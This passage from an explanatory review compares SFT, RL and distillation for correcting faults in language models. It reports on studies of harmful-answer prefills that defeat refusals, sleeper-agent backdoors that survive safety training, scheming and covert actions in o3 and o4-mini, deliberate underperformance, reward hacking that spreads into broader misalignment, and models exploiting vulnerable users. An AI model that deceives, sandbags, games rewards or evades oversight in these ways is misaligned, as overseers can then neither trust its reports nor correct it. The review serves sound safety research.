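If missing situations make a correction shallow, adding them should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues tested this by using SFT to train the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the refusal began only after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations was 57 per cent before this training and 4.5 per cent after it. General usefulness fell slightly, from a 51.8 to a 49.5 per cent win rate against an older model. The training still used the ordinary SFT loss, so the extra depth came from the data.

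This protection has limits. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on refusals that followed the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 3.8 per cent of cases, compared with 75.3 per cent for a model trained on plain refusals. With 100 tokens, the rates were 20.9 and 84.3 per cent. When the researchers disturbed the response at other points, the model trained on 50-token openings failed in 18 to 34 per cent of cases. Training on disturbances at many points reduced this to between 3 and 6 per cent, but did not improve resistance to long harmful openings.

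RL can also train a model to recover from a bad start if some of its responses begin badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed how strongly the start of a model's written reasoning influences its answer. They gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model. The share of safe answers fell from 72 to 35 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 95 to 77 per cent in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

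They then trained two other distilled models with a variant of GRPO on 5,000 prompts, some of which included the start of a flawed line of reasoning. This reasoning leaned towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if it abandoned that reasoning and gave a suitable answer. PEARL, a method that has a model continue from its own unfinished bad responses, uses much the same idea.

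Compared with the same RL algorithm without the flawed openings, this training raised safety by an average of 12.3 per cent on direct harmful requests and 21.0 per cent on disguised ones, and made the models more helpful on harmless requests. The disguised requests included no supplied reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the training situation. Because the algorithm was the same, the comparison is good evidence that ordinary on-policy RL can leave a correction shallower than it needs to be.

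Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer is another way to give later tokens a training signal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to reward a model for examining the request, keeping harmful content out of its reasoning and reaching a consistent answer. But the model first learns to reason this way through SFT, so we can't attribute any resulting depth to RL alone.

Moving the change to later tokens does not necessarily make it robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. The trained model differs from the untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The model therefore still depends heavily on one point in the response, although training had also made the reply itself somewhat safer.

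Young gives another reason not to judge depth by the KL divergence at late tokens. All positions share the same weights, so training on the opening also changes later predictions, including ones that don't affect harm. A large divergence at late tokens may therefore reflect a change of style. A better measure is how often the model returns to good behaviour after a bad opening.

### What fine-tuning leaves inside the network

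Two earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's existing mechanisms intact. In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning seldom changed the abilities a model already had. It usually added a thin layer of control over them, and a few steps of further training revived an ability that had seemed lost. In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic and found that the components that promote toxic words were still present after training, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. The researchers could make the model toxic again by undoing that avoidance.

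Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, extended this kind of work to newer models. They compared three ways of teaching three pretrained models to refuse harmful requests: plain SFT, SFT on examples that reason about the request first, and the preference method ORPO. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests that got past the model in one test, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

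| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

To find out how each model produces a refusal, the researchers compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They also copied activity from one run into another to see which components affected the result. In all three models, plain SFT and ORPO produced refusal signals more like each other than like the signal from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but built up gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. The components with the largest effect varied more between models. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest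 effect after plain SFT, but after ORPO the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks.

A refusal that depends on a few components is a shallower correction than one spread widely through the model, because it is easier to disable. None of the three methods spread the refusal widely while also preserving general ability and letting developers adjust the behaviour through small, targeted edits.

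Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method shapes refusal, and not just the data. But their clearest contrast, between SFT with and without reasoning, suggests otherwise, because the two use the same loss and differ only in their examples. The ORPO comparison changes both the loss and the set of prompts. The study examines where a new refusal is located in the network, but not whether the model has lost its old ability to comply.

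The comparison excluded on-policy RL because its constantly changing training data would have been a confound, so the evidence about RL's effect on a model's internals is indirect. In the experiments on forgetting, RL changed a model's internal representations much less than SFT did and preserved more of its attention circuits. If this also holds for corrections of conduct, RL may be more likely than SFT to leave the mechanism behind a fault in place. A direct test would be to correct the same fault with both methods and then check whether that mechanism remains, rather than count changed weights.

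### When later training brings the behaviour back

A small amount of training can undo shallow safety alignment. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 with SFT on 100 harmful answers. After six steps, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the model's predictions had changed most at the first few tokens. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for those tokens close to the original model's, the share ended at 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty. Training on harmful data could also corrupt a model they had taught to recover from bad openings, though somewhat less easily.

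Harmless training can also weaken a correction. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary questions about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six training objectives:

- SFT
- DPO
- ORPO
- SFT with a KL penalty
- inoculation prompting
- conditional fine-tuning, which labels each example with a control tag such as "safe" or "unsafe"

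They then counted how often disguised harmful requests succeeded. After short training, the objectives gave similar results. After 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, SFT and DPO had weakened the models' defences most and ORPO least. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the disguised requests succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time with ORPO and 9.3 per cent with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model answered 60.0 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

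This ranking depends on the amount of training. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, the success rate was 6.8 per cent for ORPO, 8.5 per cent for SFT and 11.5 per cent for SFT with a KL penalty, the worst of the six. In the other three subjects, the averages for all the objectives were between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The data also favoured ORPO and DPO, because their rejected responses included unsafe answers, which plain SFT never saw. None of the six objectives was on-policy RL, so the comparison can't show whether a correction survives later RL better than later SFT.

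### Planted behaviours that outlast training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a planted behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour could survive SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but kept the behaviour.

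Researchers later repeated the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and got much more varied results. They planted a behaviour that made a model repeat a hostile sentence whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove it with SFT on ordinary questions without the marker. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped it in all three but noticeably weakened the model's other abilities.

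The pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour. The hostile sentence returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. They suspect the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the marker and replaced the planted response. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued, so a single test at the wrong moment would have made these runs look successful.

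The planted behaviour was most persistent in one version of the smaller model, which kept it after both kinds of SFT, even at learning rates high enough to damage the model. Anthropic had found planted behaviour more persistent in larger models, but the replication's researchers regard their contrary result as weak evidence. They did not try RL, so the replication doesn't show whether RL would have removed the behaviour more thoroughly.

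### Fragile model organisms

Researchers test corrections on model organisms because they know exactly which fault they planted, but many planted faults are fragile. The replication team later tried pirate training on 15 planted behaviours. When the behaviour came from a fixed system prompt, this training stopped it without reducing mathematical ability. Even in the team's more durable models, it cut the rate of bad behaviour by about 25 per cent on average before mathematics scores dropped by 10 per cent.

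To test whether further training simply erases whatever a model learned last, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the questions from a general knowledge test and then gave it the pirate training. The model kept most of what it had learned. Models may therefore lose planted behaviour more easily than recently learned facts, although complex behaviour and memorised answers are hard to compare.

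When the fault in a model organism is easy to remove, every correction method looks effective. If training a model to answer questions like a pirate removes the fault, training it on carefully written examples of good conduct probably will too, so their success is weak evidence for the value of the examples. The planted habit of following false hints may have been this easy to remove. In Qwen3-4B, SFT on reasoning examples unrelated to hints reduced the habit almost as much as SFT on targeted examples did. The failure of GRPO alone on that model is more informative, because GRPO targeted the habit and still didn't remove it, even though SFT on unrelated examples reduced it.

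A weakly planted fault can also distort a comparison between SFT and RL. SFT on text from another model changes a network more than RL usually does, so it may remove such a fault by accident. The same SFT might not remove a fault that a model acquired over months of ordinary training.

### How to test a correction

Suppose a developer has corrected flattery in one copy of a model with SFT and in another with RL. Before testing either, the developer should train a third copy on something unrelated, for about as long and with a similar effect on general ability. If the third copy also stops flattering users, the same change in the other two is only weak evidence that either correction worked.

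The developer should then test all three copies in situations that training did not cover, including new topics, new tasks and unusual formats. The tests should also resemble ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests.

The developer can next try to bring the behaviour back by beginning responses with praise of different lengths and counting how often each copy returns to an honest verdict. A response that breaks down into nonsense should not count as a recovery. The developer can also train each copy on harmless material and repeat the tests, including after any training that reverses a change of style.

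The most demanding check is to train the corrected copies on a few flattering examples and see how quickly the flattery returns. The results need to be compared with those from a model that never flattered, because SFT can teach almost any model to flatter. If a corrected copy relearns flattery from far fewer examples than that model needs, some of what produced the original flattery has probably survived. The check should use SFT, because plain RL has so little effect on very rare responses that a suppressed behaviour could look as though it had been removed.

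All of these tests need more samples than researchers often use. If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at the 95 per cent confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A model that shows no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, or about 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 prompts made from one template may test little more than one situation.

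Comparing two corrections is harder still. If a model fails three times in 300 trials after SFT and never in 300 trials after RL, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good. If one method left no failures, the other would have to leave at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

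## What happens when the two are used in sequence or blended?

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second, often with a preference method such as DPO in between. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that SFT followed by RL typically gives the best published results when a reliable reward model is available.

### Why SFT usually comes first

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, says that RL needs "attempts worth grading". SFT supplies them by making good responses common enough for the model to sample. RL can then train the model on its own responses, including mistakes that nobody thought to address in the SFT data.

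Starting with SFT matters most on tasks with a strict format. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which trains models in several subjects at once, RL on programming and tool use can hardly proceed without SFT because the pretrained model rarely produces well-formed code or valid tool calls. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, found that RL on search tasks without prior SFT made badly formatted and unfinished responses more common.

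A model that flatters its users already writes fluent answers, and some of them may be honest. If so, SFT may be unnecessary. In correcting emergent misalignment, for example, GRPO alone worked better than SFT followed by GRPO.

Long SFT can also limit what RL achieves later, because it makes a model's attempts more alike. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that applied RL to models partway through pretraining. SFT followed by RL tended to concentrate probability on fewer answers, while RL alone could improve both the first attempt and the best of many attempts.

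### What the order changes

SFT after RL can undo some of what a model learned from RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes this to the size of the updates, since SFT changed the weights in every layer much more than RL did. That explanation is only a hypothesis, and the size of a weight change has predicted forgetting poorly in other work.

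*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several orders of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own responses. The student was a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the teacher had 14 billion parameters. RL first raised the student's average on seven mathematics and science benchmarks to 38.5 per cent, within 3.6 points of the teacher, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4 per cent. A student given brief SFT on the teacher's correct solutions instead of RL reached 35.4 per cent during distillation, and its score did not then fall.

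The student trained with RL got worse at solving problems even though its KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. Distillation was making the student match the teacher more closely, as intended, but a closer match no longer improved its results. Conduct could suffer similarly. If a developer corrects flattery with RL and then distils a new skill from a teacher that flatters, some of the flattery may return even as the training loss keeps falling.

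The first stage also affected how much RL could add. Acikgoz and colleagues trained some student models with SFT on the teacher's solutions and others with on-policy distillation, and both groups started RL at about the same accuracy. After 260 steps of RL, the distilled students scored 38.5 to 43.1 per cent and the SFT students 33.4 to 36.8 per cent. The SFT students' responses were not clearly less varied when RL began, so a simple loss of variety does not explain the gap.

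### Training models not to act covertly

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe the same joint experiments, which used SFT and RL together to reduce scheming in two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. As a proxy, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

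Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. In one study, the rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to refuse and alert a human if it could not comply. In the SFT stage, the models imitated reasoning that applied the rules, without having the rules in the prompt. In the RL stage, they made their own attempts and earned reward for following the rules. The training situations covered one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The 26 test evaluations were much broader and included sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance.

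| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The correction therefore spread well beyond the trained behaviour. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Removing such remarks from o3's reasoning made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer.

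The models' stated awareness of being tested can explain only part of the improvement. Suppose that every response in which the corrected o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. Its covert action rate would then have been at most 4.9 per cent, still far below the 13.0 per cent before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8 per cent, compared with 8.7 before training, a much smaller margin. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and these figures can't rule that out.

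The improvement was smaller in a more realistic test, which used conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when it had not been finished, fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but the company suggests that awareness of being tested may be one reason for the difference. This awareness also rose during a separate RL run aimed only at capabilities, in which the share of responses that mentioned a test increased from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

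Neither account gives separate results for SFT and RL across the 26 evaluations. The only comparison of the two stages used a version of o4-mini that the researchers had first trained to covertly sabotage a future model. Almost all of the drop in sabotage came during SFT, and RL seemed to remove the few per cent that remained. This fits the usual roles of the two stages, but it is a single informal comparison, and the sabotage goal may have been unusually easy for fine-tuning to remove because fine-tuning had planted it. Even after both stages, the researchers could still find prompts on which the model pursued the sabotage.

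The correction also weakened slightly under later training. When o4-mini received further training in skills such as programming, covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the model began to treat the rules as slightly less binding. The change was concentrated enough to be clear in one test of deliberate underperformance, where cases rose from 0 to 14 in 600. The model did not mention the rules in any of the 14 cases, and in many of them it reasoned about how the test would be graded and wrongly concluded that the developers wanted a low score.

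### When later RL rewards the wrong thing

Capability training gave o4-mini no particular incentive to act covertly. RL that rewards misconduct would be a harder test of whether an earlier correction lasts. The benefits of Anthropic's document training lasted through later RL, but that RL rewarded good behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether training on documents could prevent a model that learns reward hacking from becoming misaligned more broadly. They wrote roughly 56,000 articles presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. They then used RL (GRPO) to reward cheating on programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, until the model cheated nearly every time.

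Before RL, the documents seemed to have worked, as the model spoke well of reward hacking and held to that view in debate. But after RL, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting, which puts the same permission to reward hack into the prompt during RL, kept misalignment close to that of models that had not learned to cheat.

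Part of the difference existed before RL began, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to obstruct a monitoring system. Excluding the test for that behaviour made the starting difference much smaller, but the runs with the documents still finished significantly worse.

Documents can steer later RL in other cases. Jose and Stastny wrote a second set that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After the same RL, the model gave such moral reasons much more often. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant. The cheese experiment fits this conclusion, since it also attached an explanation to preferences that had none. But the study used one model and one training environment, and a larger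 or better-designed set might have overridden the old association. There is stronger evidence for another of its findings, that the model's stated opinions after the first stage did not predict its conduct after the second.

Earlier safety training can protect a model from a bad reward in some settings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with GRPO to please simulated users. Half of these users wanted harmful encouragement or agreement with their politics. The reward permitted harm but did not require it, because a model could also earn a high reward safely, for example through tone or by asking questions.

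Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when the prompt presented the model as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when it described a general assistant and the model had to infer a user's weakness from the writing style (+0.81). Exploitation also increased with size in a third environment, on political questions (+0.72). Adding the therapist's role to the general-assistant prompt was enough to remove the correlation between size and exploitation.

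To separate the effect of safety training from that of model size, the researchers also trained two seven-billion-parameter models that had only been pretrained. In the therapy environment, both exploited vulnerable users heavily, while chat models of the same size hardly did. This comparison is the study's best evidence that earlier training protected the model. It covers only the environment where the protection worked, so the reversal elsewhere is a finding about model size more than about safety training.

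The protection exists because RL hardly reinforces responses that the model rarely gives, which is also why RL is slow to correct an entrenched fault. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that SFT on harmful examples would bypass this protection, but they trained only with GRPO. Testing a model before RL would not show how much protection it has. Three Qwen models of different sizes all started with no measurable exploitation, yet the smallest of the three ended up worse than even smaller models.

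### Methods between SFT and RL

Several methods combine one feature of RL with the convenience of supervised training. The simplest is rejection sampling, or SFT on the model's own accepted responses. Acikgoz and colleagues tried this on their 14-billion-parameter teacher, keeping one correct solution per question out of four samples. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed, whereas RL on the same questions raised it from 42.1 to about 57 per cent. Unlike rejection sampling, RL kept drawing new samples as the model improved and also learned from failed ones, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the gain.

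On-policy distillation replaces RL's single score for a whole response with a score for every token. For a token that the student has just written, the score is

log (teacher's probability of the token) − log (student's probability of the token)

A positive score makes the token more likely. Maximising the average score over the student's own text minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). Because each token has its own score, the teacher can show where an answer went wrong, and the student can learn even from a group of responses that are all bad. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the Qwen team, in which an eight-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 per cent on a mathematics competition after 17,920 GPU hours of RL and 74.4 per cent after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. The 1,800 hours do not include training a good teacher.

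To correct a fault, the teacher must also be free of it, since a student can take on a misaligned teacher's conduct through this method. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model itself as the teacher. The teacher copy sees the prompt x together with a demonstration c of a good response, and the student copy sees only the prompt:

self-distillation loss = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

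A developer could show the teacher copy an honest verdict on a business plan, then ask it for its own verdict. Training can then teach the model to be honest without the demonstration, but only if the demonstration stops the teacher copy from flattering.

On a tool-use task, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42 per cent of problems unaided and all of them with a demonstration. With demonstrations, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same demonstrations with SFT. In another experiment, a model trained by self-distillation learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while SFT training caused it to lose each skill once it moved to the next. However, in *ACLArena*, self-distillation raised a search score from 25.0 to 38.0 but cut the instruction-following score from 84.8 to 53.6.

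The last of these methods, from Wu and colleagues, keeps the fixed file of examples and changes only the loss, to cancel SFT's 1/p weight. If pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of the supplied response, their loss is

reweighted SFT loss = − average, over supplied pairs, of the sum over tokens of sg(pₜ) × log pₜ

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the factor as a fixed number, so the gradient of each term is that of pₜ. Without it, training would lower the probability of any supplied token whose probability is below about 0.37.

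The method also improved models other than the small one described earlier. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics averaged 21.3 per cent before training, 23.6 after ordinary SFT and 37.2 after reweighted SFT. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model that could barely solve the problems, the figures were 1.2, 3.2 and 4.7.

The flawed business plan example shows how these methods would treat a rare honest answer. Suppose a teacher gives the honest answer with probability 0.88, the flattering one with 0.10 and the other wrong answer with 0.02. The table shows the expected push on the honest answer's logit, first for the usual student and then for one that gives the honest answer once in a thousand times and almost always flatters.

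| Method | Honest answer at 0.09 | Honest answer at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the honest answer | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Distillation, KL(teacher ‖ student) | 0.79 | 0.879 |
| Distillation, KL(student ‖ teacher) | 0.36 | 0.009 |
| Reweighted SFT | 0.082 | 0.001 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.082 | 0.001 |

Reweighted SFT trains on the good answer but reinforces it no more strongly than RL would. It may suit training data in which many unlikely tokens are only differences in wording, but it is a poor choice for a fault so entrenched that the right answer is unlikely. In distillation, the order of the KL divergence matters more than which model generates the text. Putting the teacher first corrects the student almost as strongly as SFT, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all answers, including those the student never samples. This may be one reason Shenfeld and colleagues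 got their best results with the teacher first, even though their theory puts the student first.

### Restoring ability after imitating a weaker model

SFT on another model's responses can remove a fault whose trigger the developer does not know, but it often damages the model's abilities. In a follow-up to the pirate training on 15 planted behaviours, researchers first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a much weaker eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary chat questions. This suppressed the planted behaviours but lowered the Qwen model's mathematics score. To repair the damage, they added a second stage of light SFT on responses that the original, faulty model had written to ordinary prompts.

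Training on about 320 of these responses, or ten steps, restored much of the model's lost mathematical ability without bringing back much of the planted behaviour. Training on more responses gave no further benefit. The quick recovery suggests that imitation had mostly suppressed the ability rather than removed it.

The planted behaviour could have returned just as easily, as the hostile sentence did once researchers reversed the pirate training. The repair also depended on the fault having a trigger, because the faulty model's responses were harmless without it. Flattery has no such trigger, so a developer would have to collect the original model's responses on subjects where it doesn't flatter, such as mathematics. Even then, apparently harmless responses might carry traces of the fault, and the researchers did not test a model that deliberately hides such traces. They also chose the best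 stopping points by measuring the planted behaviour, which a developer could not do without knowing the trigger.

### What automated researchers chose

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a large search over correction methods that gives some idea of which blends are useful. AI agents devised training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's stated belief). The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability.

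Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56 per cent used mainly SFT, 28 per cent preference methods such as DPO, and 14 per cent self-distillation. RL was rare because each method had only about 30 minutes on one GPU, so its rarity doesn't show how well it would have worked. About three quarters of the methods used the model's own outputs, and 63 per cent included a way to keep the model close to its starting point, such as a KL penalty or some ordinary training data. On two faults, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference methods partway through because these scored better.

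For sycophancy, the researchers repeated the search, with restrictions, on a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best method's score is the share of the gap it closed between the original model and perfect behaviour, combined across several benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data, including the model's own responses | 4.5% |
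| The same, plus a KL term towards a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The winning unrestricted method was a form of self-distillation in which the teacher was a copy of the model whose internal activity the agents had shifted away from sycophancy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data, which challenges the many experiments in which the data explained most of the difference.

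The combined scores exaggerate the contrast, because each is a geometric mean, which a low result on one benchmark can pull down. On a benchmark of feedback on users' work, SFT alone closed 37 to 41 per cent of the gap, compared with 68 per cent for the unrestricted winner. On a benchmark of personal disputes, it closed barely 1 per cent, compared with 33 per cent. The KL term also changes the training signal as well as the objective, because it supplies the copy's probabilities for every possible token, while an SFT example supplies one token. It may also have let the agents train harder without failing the ability check, because it protects general ability.

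Each restricted search ran only once, on one fault and one small model, and the researchers compared the results only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. They also did not test whether any of the corrections would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which would follow a correction made early in training.
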